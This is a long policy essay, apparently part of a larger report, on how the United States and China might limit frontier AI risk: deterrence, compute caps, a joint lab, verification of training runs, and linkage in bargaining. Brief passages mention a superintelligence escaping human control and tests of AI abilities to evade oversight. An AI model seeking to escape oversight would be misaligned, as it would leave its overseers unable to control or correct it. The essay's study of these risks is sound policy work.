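The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how long a recursion would take to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that it might take only days or weeks, which would make a recursion useless as a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja think that most projections point to months or years. They add that if Abecassis is right, states could use better monitoring to enforce an earlier line. That is reasonable, but an earlier line would also cover more of the research that companies do for commercial reasons.

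MAIM's punishments also affect the near-term contest. An attack on a data centre that also serves banks and armed forces could look like an attack on the whole country. Delaney's list of measures for governments that favour MAIM includes building data centres in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure. It also includes stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on and can use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But weaker security also makes it easier to steal a model, so a country would give up some of its near-term advantage to make the frontier contest more stable.

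Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplies three guesses: a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it will then seriously damage American AI projects, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. He treats the three as largely independent, though he also says China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

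Some at RAND would rather not draw a line. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different rates in different fields, so that no single moment would justify an attack. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also keep up with China and make its own infrastructure harder to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and seeks to avoid disrupting American progress.

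These plans are easy to combine with near-term competition because they do not limit how fast either side develops AI. They might well reduce the risk of war or help a country recover from a terrorist attack. They offer much less protection against a superintelligence that nobody controls, because a society might not be able to recover from that. Mazarr's plan does include work on keeping AI under control, but if he is wrong that progress will be gradual, there may not be time to finish that work.

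### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would restrict AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which is how he describes AGI. Such AI can act independently, handle many kinds of task and do them very well. He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine all three traits at or above the level of the most capable humans.

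Developers could still build what Aguirre calls *Tool AI*, which lacks at least one of these properties or has firm guarantees of human control. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely capable but narrow. Tool AI might even be general and highly capable if it only answered questions and could do very little on its own.

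Aguirre would use the law to discourage companies from building full AGI. Anyone who made or operated a system with all three properties would face strict liability and have to pay for any harm it caused, even if they had been careful. In some cases, executives could face criminal charges. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or otherwise safe enough.

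Aguirre proposes a blunter measure against superintelligence, a *compute threshold*, which applies special rules to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). He starts with a cap of 10^27 FLOP and also counts the computation used to run the model. A second cap would limit an AI system's running speed to 10^20 FLOP per second. Governments would enforce both caps with the help of the few companies that design and make advanced chips. For example, a chip could stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence, or connect only to chips on an approved list.

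He does not expect anyone to impose this on a great power. The United States and China would each have to decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence, then use an agreement to make sure the other did the same. He gives the example of armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which are probably possible but no military has chosen to create.

Aguirre also argues that states would give up little by stopping there. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained anything bigger. If that is right, the spillover from racing is small, and two states could compete for decades over how well they use Tool AI.

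But his line would restrict some of the products that customers and armed forces now want most. Businesses are buying AI agents because the agents are capable, can do many different jobs and need less supervision than chatbots. The same qualities make the newest models useful in cyber operations. An intelligence agency might more readily accept a limit on the size of its next model than a rule against letting its current one act independently.

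Autonomy may also be easy to add later. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to keep people from easily turning a very general and capable system into an autonomous one. Liability law could deal with this inside a country, because a court can find out what a company did after something has gone wrong. It would not work between rival countries, because China, for example, can't sue the National Security Agency, and a passive model looks much like an autonomous one from abroad. Rival governments would have to rely mostly on the compute caps.

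### MIRI's limit on the size of training runs

Scher and colleagues also rely on compute thresholds, but set them much lower. Their draft agreement has four main rules for training:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need permission, must accept monitoring and may use only approved methods.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, they may do as they like.
- A model that existed before the agreement may receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

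The agreement would let people keep using the AI models they already have. It would also allow exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology, some above the 10^24 limit.

The draft would require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility, to stop anyone from training a large model in secret. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they perform about 1.6×10^16 operations per second and would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Real training runs waste much of a chip's capacity, so four years is more realistic. Someone trying to evade the rule would therefore have to train for years or use a much larger cluster, which would be harder to hide.

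The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, on which each would have a veto. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP, in writing and on site. Those 16 chips could complete a run of that size in about a week at full speed, so the rule would cover some fairly small companies. The agreement leaves room for commercial competition, but the inspectors' power to withhold approval could entangle the two contests, even apart from the problem of what they might learn on site. A Chinese inspector could hold up an American firm's new software product until Washington relaxed its chip controls, and an American inspector could do the same to a Chinese firm.

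A ceiling also helps whoever is behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They accept that their proposed agreement would give up the American technological lead. American companies would keep their best existing models but could not train better ones to stay ahead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a frontrunner that agreed to pause still had an excellent chance of winning, whereas under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, nobody wins while the ban lasts, which could be decades.

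The penalties start with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, members could disrupt the forbidden project by other means, so MIRI's plan also relies on sabotage or force as a last resort. Its advantage over MAIM is that members would have agreed beforehand on the numerical limits that define a violation, though they could still disagree about whether one had occurred.

Scher and colleagues say that neither government is currently worried enough to accept the full agreement. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

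### What each cap would catch

The caps proposed by Aguirre and MIRI differ by a factor of 1,000. The table compares them with estimates of the computation that went into four existing models. The estimates for the first two models, which are open-weight, come from Scher and colleagues. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are also published estimates, which the models' developers have not confirmed.

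| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^24 | Compared with 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4×10^24 | 4 times the cap | 0.4% of the cap |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5×10^24 | 5 times the cap | 0.5% of the cap |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2×10^25 | 20 times the cap | 2% of the cap |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5×10^26 | 500 times the cap | 50% of the cap |

All four exceed the lower cap, but none exceeds the higher one. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow a model trained with as much computation as GPT-4, but not one trained with as much as Grok 4. AlphaFold is far below all of these limits. By Aguirre's figures, it took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, or roughly 2×10^20 FLOP, so even MIRI would let anyone train a similar model without permission.

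Under MIRI's agreement, xAI could keep selling Grok 4 but could not train a new model of that size. Any further training of Grok 4 would have to stay below 0.02% of the original amount; for GPT-4, the limit is 0.5%. That might be enough to fix some faults or adapt a model to a new job, but companies now improve their products much more between releases. In practice, the agreement would come close to freezing general-purpose models, while leaving companies free to compete over how they used them.

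When Aguirre proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in March 2025, it was above anything developers had trained. It would therefore have placed almost no burden on the industry, but it also would have given no protection against any system developers could build at the time.

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues prefer a low cap because setting it too high could be fatal. A government more worried about losing markets would want a high one. Military and economic competition can be governed separately from the shared risks only if some cap is low enough to prevent a catastrophe and high enough to leave each side most of what it wants from AI. If dangerous systems turn out to need less computation than the products that companies most want to sell, no such cap exists.

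### Why a fixed cap weakens

Even a cap on training computation set at the right level would become too high as algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three every year.

Suppose a cap is just low enough to prevent some dangerous capability today. A developer wants the same capability from a run only one tenth as large as the cap, so training has to become ten times as efficient. At threefold a year, that takes log 10 ÷ log 3 years, or about 2.1. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would take about 1.3 years. The same calculation gives the time for runs of other sizes:

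| Size of the run | Improving threefold a year | Improving sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 of the cap | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
| 1/10 of the cap | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 1/100 of the cap | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1/1,000 of the cap | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

The last row spans the full gap between the two proposals' compute thresholds. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, then in a little over six years a run that MIRI's proposal permits could match a model trained today with 10^27 FLOP.

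The third row is a bigger problem for MIRI's thresholds. After about four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which the agreement would not monitor, could produce the capability that now takes 10^24. A cluster of 16 H100s could complete that run in a week or two. To prevent this, the two governments would have to keep lowering the limit on the size of cluster that people may own without supervision. If the limit fell threefold a year, it would be less than one H100 after three years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and say that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

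For this reason, their agreement also bans research aimed at more capable general AI. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. If the ban worked, efficiency would improve more slowly or stop improving, and the cap would last much longer.

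A research ban restricts near-term competition much more than a cap does, because the algorithms that make a superintelligence easier to train also make ordinary commercial models cheaper. A company that could not look for them would lose one of the most important ways it competes now. Scher and colleagues want to keep the ban narrow and allow work on specialised AI, but they admit that the ban may have to be fairly broad within the field.

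Progress is also less steady than the table suggests. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. The treaty's director-general could respond to such an invention by lowering the thresholds at once, but only for 30 days. Keeping them lower would require the agreement of both the United States and China, and if one of them had made the discovery, it would have a strong reason to refuse.

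Aguirre expects his caps to become harder to maintain too, as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. He mainly wants the caps to buy time, and thinks they might eventually have to be replaced by rules based on what a system can do.

Training caps also do not cover *inference*, the computation used to run a model. With more inference, a model's owner can let it reason for longer, make a thousand attempts at a problem and keep the best, or run many copies that work together. Scher and colleagues date this approach to OpenAI's o-series of models, and see it as an early sign that AI progress may come to depend less on large training runs. A government that spent enough on inference might get results from a permitted model that would otherwise require a forbidden one.

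Aguirre suggests a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for a data centre, which by his rough conversion is about 100,000 H100s. A data centre running at that limit would perform 10^24 operations, the most MIRI would permit for a training run, in a little under three hours. It could therefore use that much computation more than eight times a day without training any models.

Inference can also help to train new models. Developers already "distil" large models into smaller, cheaper ones, using the large model's answers as training material. If a treaty's cap covered only the small model's training, a company could get around it by using a large model it had trained before the treaty. A cap like Aguirre's, which covers everything that goes into a model's output, might prevent this, but inspectors would need to know where the training material came from.

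Aguirre's speed limit is an attempt to limit inference, which is also how companies serve their customers and how armed forces use AI from day to day. The same chips could run a million copies of a model for separate customers or for a single research project. To catch the research project without stopping the customers' use, inspectors would have to find out what the copies were doing, a kind of judgement that a training cap doesn't require.

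Scher and colleagues accept that controlling inference would need more invasive measures. They want to stop training early, partly so that nobody builds a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. That argument weakens with each larger model developers train before an agreement takes effect.

### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose letting the United States and China have the most capable systems at the same time. They consider AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because countries that limited frontier AI would lose new medicines and a great deal of wealth, whereas those that limited nuclear missiles could spend the money on something more useful. But because a model is software, either country could give the other a copy at almost no cost. If both always had the same models, neither could use a better one to dominate the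 other.

A simple promise to share would not be credible, because either state could keep its best model secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two governments merge a leading lab from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and make the merged lab the best in the world. It would hire the top researchers and receive both governments' AI investment. Each country would get its own version of every model, adjusted to its politics and values. Each would also get roughly half of the computing power for running models, since a state with 10,000 times less computing power could run 10,000 times fewer copies.

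Economic and military competition could otherwise continue. Both states would stick to the arrangement because neither could do better alone. No inspectorate would enforce it, at least in the version Goldstein and Salib describe.

In Grieco's formula, sharing would remove the gap between the two states' gains from frontier models. In the worked example, it would reduce g to about zero, so neither state would have a reason to race by itself. Tan similarly suggests that the winner should guarantee the loser part of the prize.

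The plan depends on the joint lab staying ahead, so it may still need to draw a line around the most capable systems. Each government could secretly improve its own copy of the shared model. It would start with everything the lab knew, so it might need only a modest effort to get ahead. Goldstein and Salib hope that the lab's talent and money would prevent this. To guarantee the lab's lead, the two governments would probably have to limit what their own companies and military laboratories did, and let each other verify compliance.

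Sharing computing power may be even harder to accept than sharing models. An equal division would require the United States to give up the advantage that its chip export controls preserve, in return for protection against a danger that many of its leaders doubt. Even with an equal division, if Ding is right about the importance of adoption, the country that put the shared models to use faster would still pull ahead. That might be acceptable, because a race to adopt the same models is much less dangerous than a race to build new ones.

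Goldstein and Salib recount that Ronald Reagan, on a walk with Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985, asked whether the two superpowers could put their differences aside if aliens invaded. Gorbachev agreed that they could. This was easy to agree on because neither government hoped to use aliens against the other.

A joint lab could also cause the shared catastrophe. Goldstein and Salib expect that, without a rival close behind, it could go slowly and test its systems carefully. But it would have the best researchers and the most chips in the world. If both governments thought the risk of losing control was small, they might build a superintelligence together sooner than either would have alone.

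## What safety cooperation reveals to a rival

Even modest safety cooperation passes information between rivals. Scientists who explain how to keep a model under control also reveal something about how to build one, and inspectors who count chips for a treaty learn how much computing power the other side could use in a war. A joint laboratory would share nearly everything, and few governments would agree to one. A state that expects its rival to learn too much may refuse to cooperate even against a danger it fears.

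### Locks for other countries' bombs

A *permissive action link* is a lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union, because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

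RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) contrasts this success with the United States' failure to cooperate in the same way with China and Pakistan, although circumstances tended to favour sharing. American experts had dealt with their Soviet counterparts before, but they had no such history with China or Pakistan, which hindered cooperation. American policymakers also feared that better locks would increase the danger in Pakistan, because leaders who felt more confident of their control over launches might keep their weapons at a higher state of readiness.

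RAND has the same worry about AI, that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations drive faster. If AI became more reliable, Chinese forces could use it for more important jobs, including some it still wasn't reliable enough to do.

In the g example, lowering the risk turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If a shared safety technique lowered the risk that much, two states that had been holding back would start to race, and each one's expected loss would rise from 0 to 3. But if both were already racing, it would drop from 15 to 3. Neither government currently caps the size of its companies' models, so on these numbers sharing would probably do more good than harm.

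That calculation leaves out any direct help the technique gives a rival. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas RAND describes three ways in which safety research can make AI more capable:

- Some techniques do both jobs at once. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This can make it safer, but it also makes it more useful to whoever does the rating.
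- A rival can put some techniques to another use. A test of how well a model attacks computer networks could also help to train it to attack them.
- Some research leads to unexpected discoveries. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have occasionally found ways to build more efficient ones, which particularly helps developers who are short of chips, as many in China are.

China's researchers would probably discover most of this on their own eventually. RAND accepts this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. This knowledge is also hard to keep within the United States. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

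### Which research gives least away

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of safety research by asking whether cooperation in each would advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information (such as weak points in a power grid), or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm.

| Area | What it covers | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
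| Verification | Ways to check claims about a model or data centre | A rival could plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance, and work on hardware may expose details of chips |
| Protocols | Shared safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents | States may bend the standards to suit their own industries |
| Infrastructure | Shared software and computing power | A rival could use it for other work or tamper with it |
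| Evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how safe they are | Methods that draw out a model's full ability can also improve it, and some tests require sensitive knowledge |

They judge verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation. Verification research mostly helps one side confirm what the other has already claimed. A better way to measure the computation in a training run, for example, does not help anyone train a better model. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know.

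These ratings are the judgement of 22 authors, and they cover only the risks of cooperating. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits to later work, so the safest topics on their list are not necessarily the most valuable. A common form for reporting accidents would reveal almost nothing to a rival, but it would not help anyone control a superintelligence.

The risk also varies within each area. Tests of cyber abilities are among the most sensitive because a short lead matters so much there. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) say rivals can discuss the technical details of tests for abilities that could help an AI escape human oversight at low risk. They also suggest sharing methods for detecting unusual behaviour by AI systems and for preventing them from seeking too much influence. If they are right, knowledge about loss of control is safer to share than knowledge about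 misuse. Human feedback is an exception, because this method for steering models also helps make them useful to customers.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace offers the rule of thumb that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. The idea is sensible, but nobody can measure safety in percentages, and if American companies already had the technique, only China would gain the 2% in capability. Where a technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss their general approaches to testing.

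RAND favors talks that avoid technical subjects and cover risk management and incident reporting. The United States might learn more than it gave away in such talks. China's three AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how to do it.

### What experts give away in conversation

Much of the contact between American and Chinese experts takes place in *track II* dialogues, unofficial meetings of people who do not represent their governments. Guest and Williams worry that participants might pass on know-how, or disclose how capable their country's AI is when their government would rather keep that secret. Some might do so deliberately to build trust, and others by accident, because it is difficult to discuss which research a company is funding without hinting at what its models can do.

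A rival could use hints from safety cooperation in several ways. If it learned that a country's cyber defences were very strong, it might invest in better attacks or compete in other ways. If it learned that the AI running a power grid was easy to fool, it would know what to target. It might also act more boldly once it was less uncertain about what it faced.

Guest and Williams are less sure whether disclosure makes a race more intense. They cite one formal model in which disclosure makes the race more dangerous, and a later one in which it does so only if a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning. Both models assume that each developer behaves as a single, rational player.

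Sheehan thinks some disclosure is the purpose of talking. If leaders know nothing about their rival's precautions, they will assume it takes none. An American official can't simply believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk seriously, but a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about it, which inspections can't show.

Experts would find it hard to describe their precautions without revealing their capabilities, though it is possible in principle. The most convincing reason to fear an ability is having seen it in an unreleased model, so explaining a precaution can reveal what that model can do.

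### Transparency against security

This problem is more serious with monitoring because inspectors go looking for information. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that few arms control agreements are made because a deal has to meet two requirements at once. The monitoring must be good enough to catch cheating (*transparency*), but it must not give the inspecting side too much of a military advantage (*security*). The paper uses this to explain why states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though limits would save them money and each could prove its compliance by letting the other side look.

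They set this out in a model where one state might secretly arm and the other watches. If the watching state relies on its own spies, a deal can hold only when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in any one period, and τ is the chance that spies detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war. G is what the cheating state gains from arming successfully, compared with what it gets if the deal collapses. c is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight states give to the next period compared with this one. The left side is the most the watching state can offer for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that a cheating state will lose it. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

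With the invented values δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 4 and c = 0.05, spies need only an 8% chance of catching an unfinished effort in each period if λ is 0.1, but a 94% chance if λ is 0.5. Coe and Vaynman assume that quick success is unlikely, so the second case fits their model poorly, but it is directly relevant to AI. If a developer could finish a forbidden training run before its rival had a second chance to detect it, spying would have to be nearly perfect, and the rival would ask for inspections.

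Inspections raise τ, but they also improve the inspecting side's prospects in a war or an arms race and worsen the inspected side's. If the inspecting side gains enough, it does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. The inspected side can foresee this, so it refuses inspections.

In Coe and Vaynman's most striking example, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain likewise resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could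 not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker.

Other scholars put more blame on domestic politics, because hawks in each country can always demand stricter checks. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have this power only because the monitoring that would satisfy them is so dangerous to the other side. The two explanations are compatible, and Daley's account of how monitoring AI could go wrong includes both.

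### Declaring large training runs

Under the bargain Daley envisions, the United States and China could proceed with training runs above a certain size only if they declared them in advance and accepted monitoring. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A secretariat run by both countries would compare reports of chip use with lists of chips and other evidence, and could request a visit if it found discrepancies. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on its consequences.

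The secretariat needs to know only whether each run exceeded the threshold. But the size of a run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's full speed, the fraction of that speed achieved and the running time. For example, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed for 30 days perform about 10^26 operations. Anyone who verifies the total by checking each of these factors learns how many chips the site has and how efficiently its owner can use them, both of which a rival would like to know.

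The table lists the information Daley thinks a monitor might request, a likely reason for each request, and what a rival could learn from the information.

| Request | Likely reason | What a rival could also learn |
|---|---|---|
| List of chips | To find clusters missing from the declarations | How much computing the country could mobilise |
| How the chips are connected | To see whether they could work on a single run | Where the bottlenecks are |
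| How busy the chips are | To add up the computation | How much capacity is spare and how often it fails |
| Network traffic | To see whether several sites are sharing a run | Which sites do national-security work |
| The training work itself | To check that the records are true | How a laboratory organises its most valuable process |

China would have another reason to object to the first row. A complete list of its chips would show Washington how well the export controls were working and which chips had got around them.

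Over time, even very limited reports might show how often a laboratory runs large experiments. A rival could combine them with satellite pictures, electricity use, job advertisements and published research to estimate when the next model is due. It could also store the reports and reanalyse them years later with better AI. A government deciding what to disclose therefore has to guess what a rival will be able to infer from it with future AI.

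Jane Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that new technology that improves monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, because it also improves espionage. Daley thinks this problem is self-reinforcing with AI. A government that fears exposure shares less data, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country cite this uncertainty and demand stricter proof. That requires more intrusive inspections, which make the first government more afraid of exposure.

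In the 1963 dispute over inspections, the two sides could argue about a single number. In an AI agreement, they would have to settle how large a secret training run monitors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability, and how to count a run split among several sites. As with the test ban, opponents can exploit technical doubts about each answer. Some of their objections will be sound, but outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

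### How to disclose less

Daley's answer is a design requirement he calls *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore what they shouldn't see. The inspected country should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

Engineers have proposed many ways to do parts of this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and finds that many of the same measures recur. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware measures from deployable to speculative and concludes that those a treaty would need most are the least mature.

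The deployable measures work by describing what a data centre does, so they also disclose much of what a rival wants to know. They mostly rely on information that companies already collect. Cloud providers record which chips a customer uses and for how long, and power meters show roughly how heavily a data centre is being used. Software can also estimate from power use and network activity whether a cluster is training AI. It was right 95% of the time in one set of tests, but nobody had systematically tried to evade it. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a large climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often they would cause false alarms.

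A tamper-evident log lets an inspector detect whether a company has changed its old records. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry also has to change all the later ones, and the latest code will no longer match the copy an inspector kept. The log does not keep the records private, and it cannot show that the original entries were true.

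The entries are trustworthy only if something independent of the company writes them. One option is to build the meter into the chip. The H100 already counts its operations to help find faults, but its owner could tamper with the count through the chip's control software. In a stronger design, a second processor sits in a sealed case with the AI chip and checks everything that goes in or out. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them, or five and a half to eight years in all. If training efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, by then a run between 1/420 and 1/6,600 of the threshold could produce what a run at the threshold produces today.

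*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another option that avoids new chips, a "Secure Gateway Device" that would sit on a cluster's network connections and record the traffic for later checking. Avoiding new chips would matter between rivals, because neither would want to rely on a meter inside a chip the other had designed. So far the device is only a schematic design. It would miss any cluster that a country had failed to declare, a problem outside the paper's scope.

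The most attractive remedy in theory is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without disclosing anything else. A laboratory could prove that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations without revealing how many chips it used or what it was training. But Ansari lists cryptographic proof of training among the least mature measures. Proofs about running a finished model are simpler and have progressed further. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports experiments with a method that requires less computation to prove that a company ran a particular model correctly. This could help detect a company that secretly substituted one model for another, but it would not show the size of a training run.

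Proof becomes harder still if a treaty limits what models can do instead of how much computation goes into them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a company that has used AI to design a drug and must show a prospective partner that the molecule works, which takes a laboratory test as well as mathematics. The paper cites earlier results showing limits on how quickly anyone can check a computation that depends on outside judgements or measurements, even when nothing has to be kept private. Whether a model is dangerous also depends on tests and judgement, so a limit on computation is much easier to check privately than a limit on dangerous capabilities.

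The other half of Daley's requirement is an account of what the monitors passed on, and work on commercial privacy has come closest to providing one. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) presents CORDE, a system for AI services that handle private data. It runs the AI in one sealed part of a processor and keeps a ledger in another. Before any of a user's data can leave, the system has to record what the data is and who will receive it, then wait for the ledger to confirm. A treaty secretariat could use something similar to show China exactly what it had told the Americans, and vice versa. But both countries would have to trust the sealed processors, and CORDE was designed to protect customers from companies, not great powers from each other.

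Daley also mentions work on minimal disclosure, which measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. He does not think this shows that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. As of late 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a system that could.

### What even perfect privacy would leave exposed

If all of this worked, inspectors at a declared site could confirm the size of a training run and learn very little else. Commercial secrets and military work in the same building would be fairly safe. In this respect, monitoring could serve the frontier contest without much affecting the near-term one.

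Undeclared sites are a harder problem. To be confident that China has no secret cluster, the United States needs to know roughly how many advanced chips China has and where they are. Cryptographic proofs about known data centres can't provide that, so the United States would have to use chip lists, shipping records, satellites and spies. The total number of chips is also a measure of economic and military strength, so disclosing it gives a rival useful information. How useful depends on what the rival already knows, which may be quite a lot about the largest sites and much less about the smaller ones.

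How much a rival learns also depends on the type of agreement. Under Daley's proposal, a rival learns from each declaration that a new model is coming. This information has military value because the model may be able to break into the rival's networks, and it can't be filtered out because the agreement requires each side to disclose it. An intelligence agency that planned to use the model would lose some of its surprise, while its targets would gain time to repair their systems. A cap would reveal less, because if both sides only had to prove that no training run exceeded the limit, neither would learn when or how often the other was training. A stricter agreement could therefore reveal less than a looser one, though both sides would have to give up much more in other ways.

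Daley wants the two countries to start testing monitoring methods together before negotiating any treaty. Laboratories, chip companies and independent scientists would find out what each method can detect, how much information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Bucknall and colleagues consider this kind of research relatively safe to share, and they would guard against hidden flaws by developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find faults. The precedent for this joint testing is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested ideas that negotiators later used for verifying the 1996 ban on nuclear tests. The group's work took two decades, and Daley thinks an AI version would have to work much faster.

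## How bargaining ties separate issues together

Suppose inspectors could check every large training run and learn nothing else. Either government could still suspend the inspections over a tariff dispute, or agree to them only in exchange for chips. Both are examples of *issue linkage*, the practice of making conduct or concessions on one issue depend on what the other side does on another. Linkage can produce agreements that neither side would have accepted if the issues were negotiated separately, but it can also wreck agreements that would otherwise have worked.

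*The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980) uses simple games like the prisoner's dilemma to distinguish three forms of linkage. In *mutual* linkage, both states do badly if each acts independently, so each makes its own conduct depend on the other's. *Threat-induced* linkage is closer to blackmail. Stein mentions hostage-taking, where the threat is hard to judge because killing the hostages is irreversible. *Coerced* linkage may help explain why small allies sometimes have so much influence over large ones.

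### Trades across issues

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, thought that most of the well-known linkage proposals came from countries trying to use a strong position on one issue to gain an advantage on others. But they also thought that linking issues could benefit both sides. Two countries can trade concessions for the same reason that they trade goods, because each values some things more than the other does.

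Here is an example with invented numbers. An agreement to monitor large training runs would benefit the United States by 10 but harm China by 2, because China worries more about what inspectors would see. Looser chip controls would benefit China by 6 but harm the United States by 4.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alone | +10 | −2 |
| Looser chip controls alone | −4 | +6 |
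| Both together | +6 | +4 |

Each deal would fail alone because one side would reject it, but both sides would accept the package because each loses a little on one issue and gains more on the other. If the United States lost 12 from looser controls, the package would be worth −2 to it and it would refuse. Just and Netanyahu (2000) make the same point more generally in *The importance of structure in linking games*. Linking can succeed when the issues favor opposite sides by similar amounts, but even then it isn't always better than handling them separately.

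Adding issues can also destroy a deal. Suppose China insists that the package include an end to American arms sales to Taiwan, which is worth 5 to China and −9 to the United States. The package is now worth −3 to the United States, which refuses all of it, including the monitoring. Sebenius (1983) shows in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding or removing issues can create a range of possible agreements, enlarge it, shrink it or eliminate it. He also warns that larger packages bring complexity and unforeseen connections.

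Linked talks can also be more informative. If a government says that its only demand is vital, its rival learns little, because any government would say so. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) finds that when there are two or more issues, states can sometimes show which one matters more to them without having to sacrifice anything to prove it. A government that offers to give way on chips in exchange for monitoring reveals something about how much it fears an accident, which a speech about AI safety might not.

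### Punishing a breach on one issue by ending another

Governments also have to keep an agreement after they sign it. With no court to enforce it, each side complies only while it expects to lose more from a breakdown than it would gain by cheating. McGinnis (1986), in *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, studied two players who face several repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each can threaten to end cooperation on one issue if the other cheats on another, which may sustain cooperation that would be irrational if each issue stood alone. Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, describes this effect as a surplus of credibility on one issue making up for a deficit on another.

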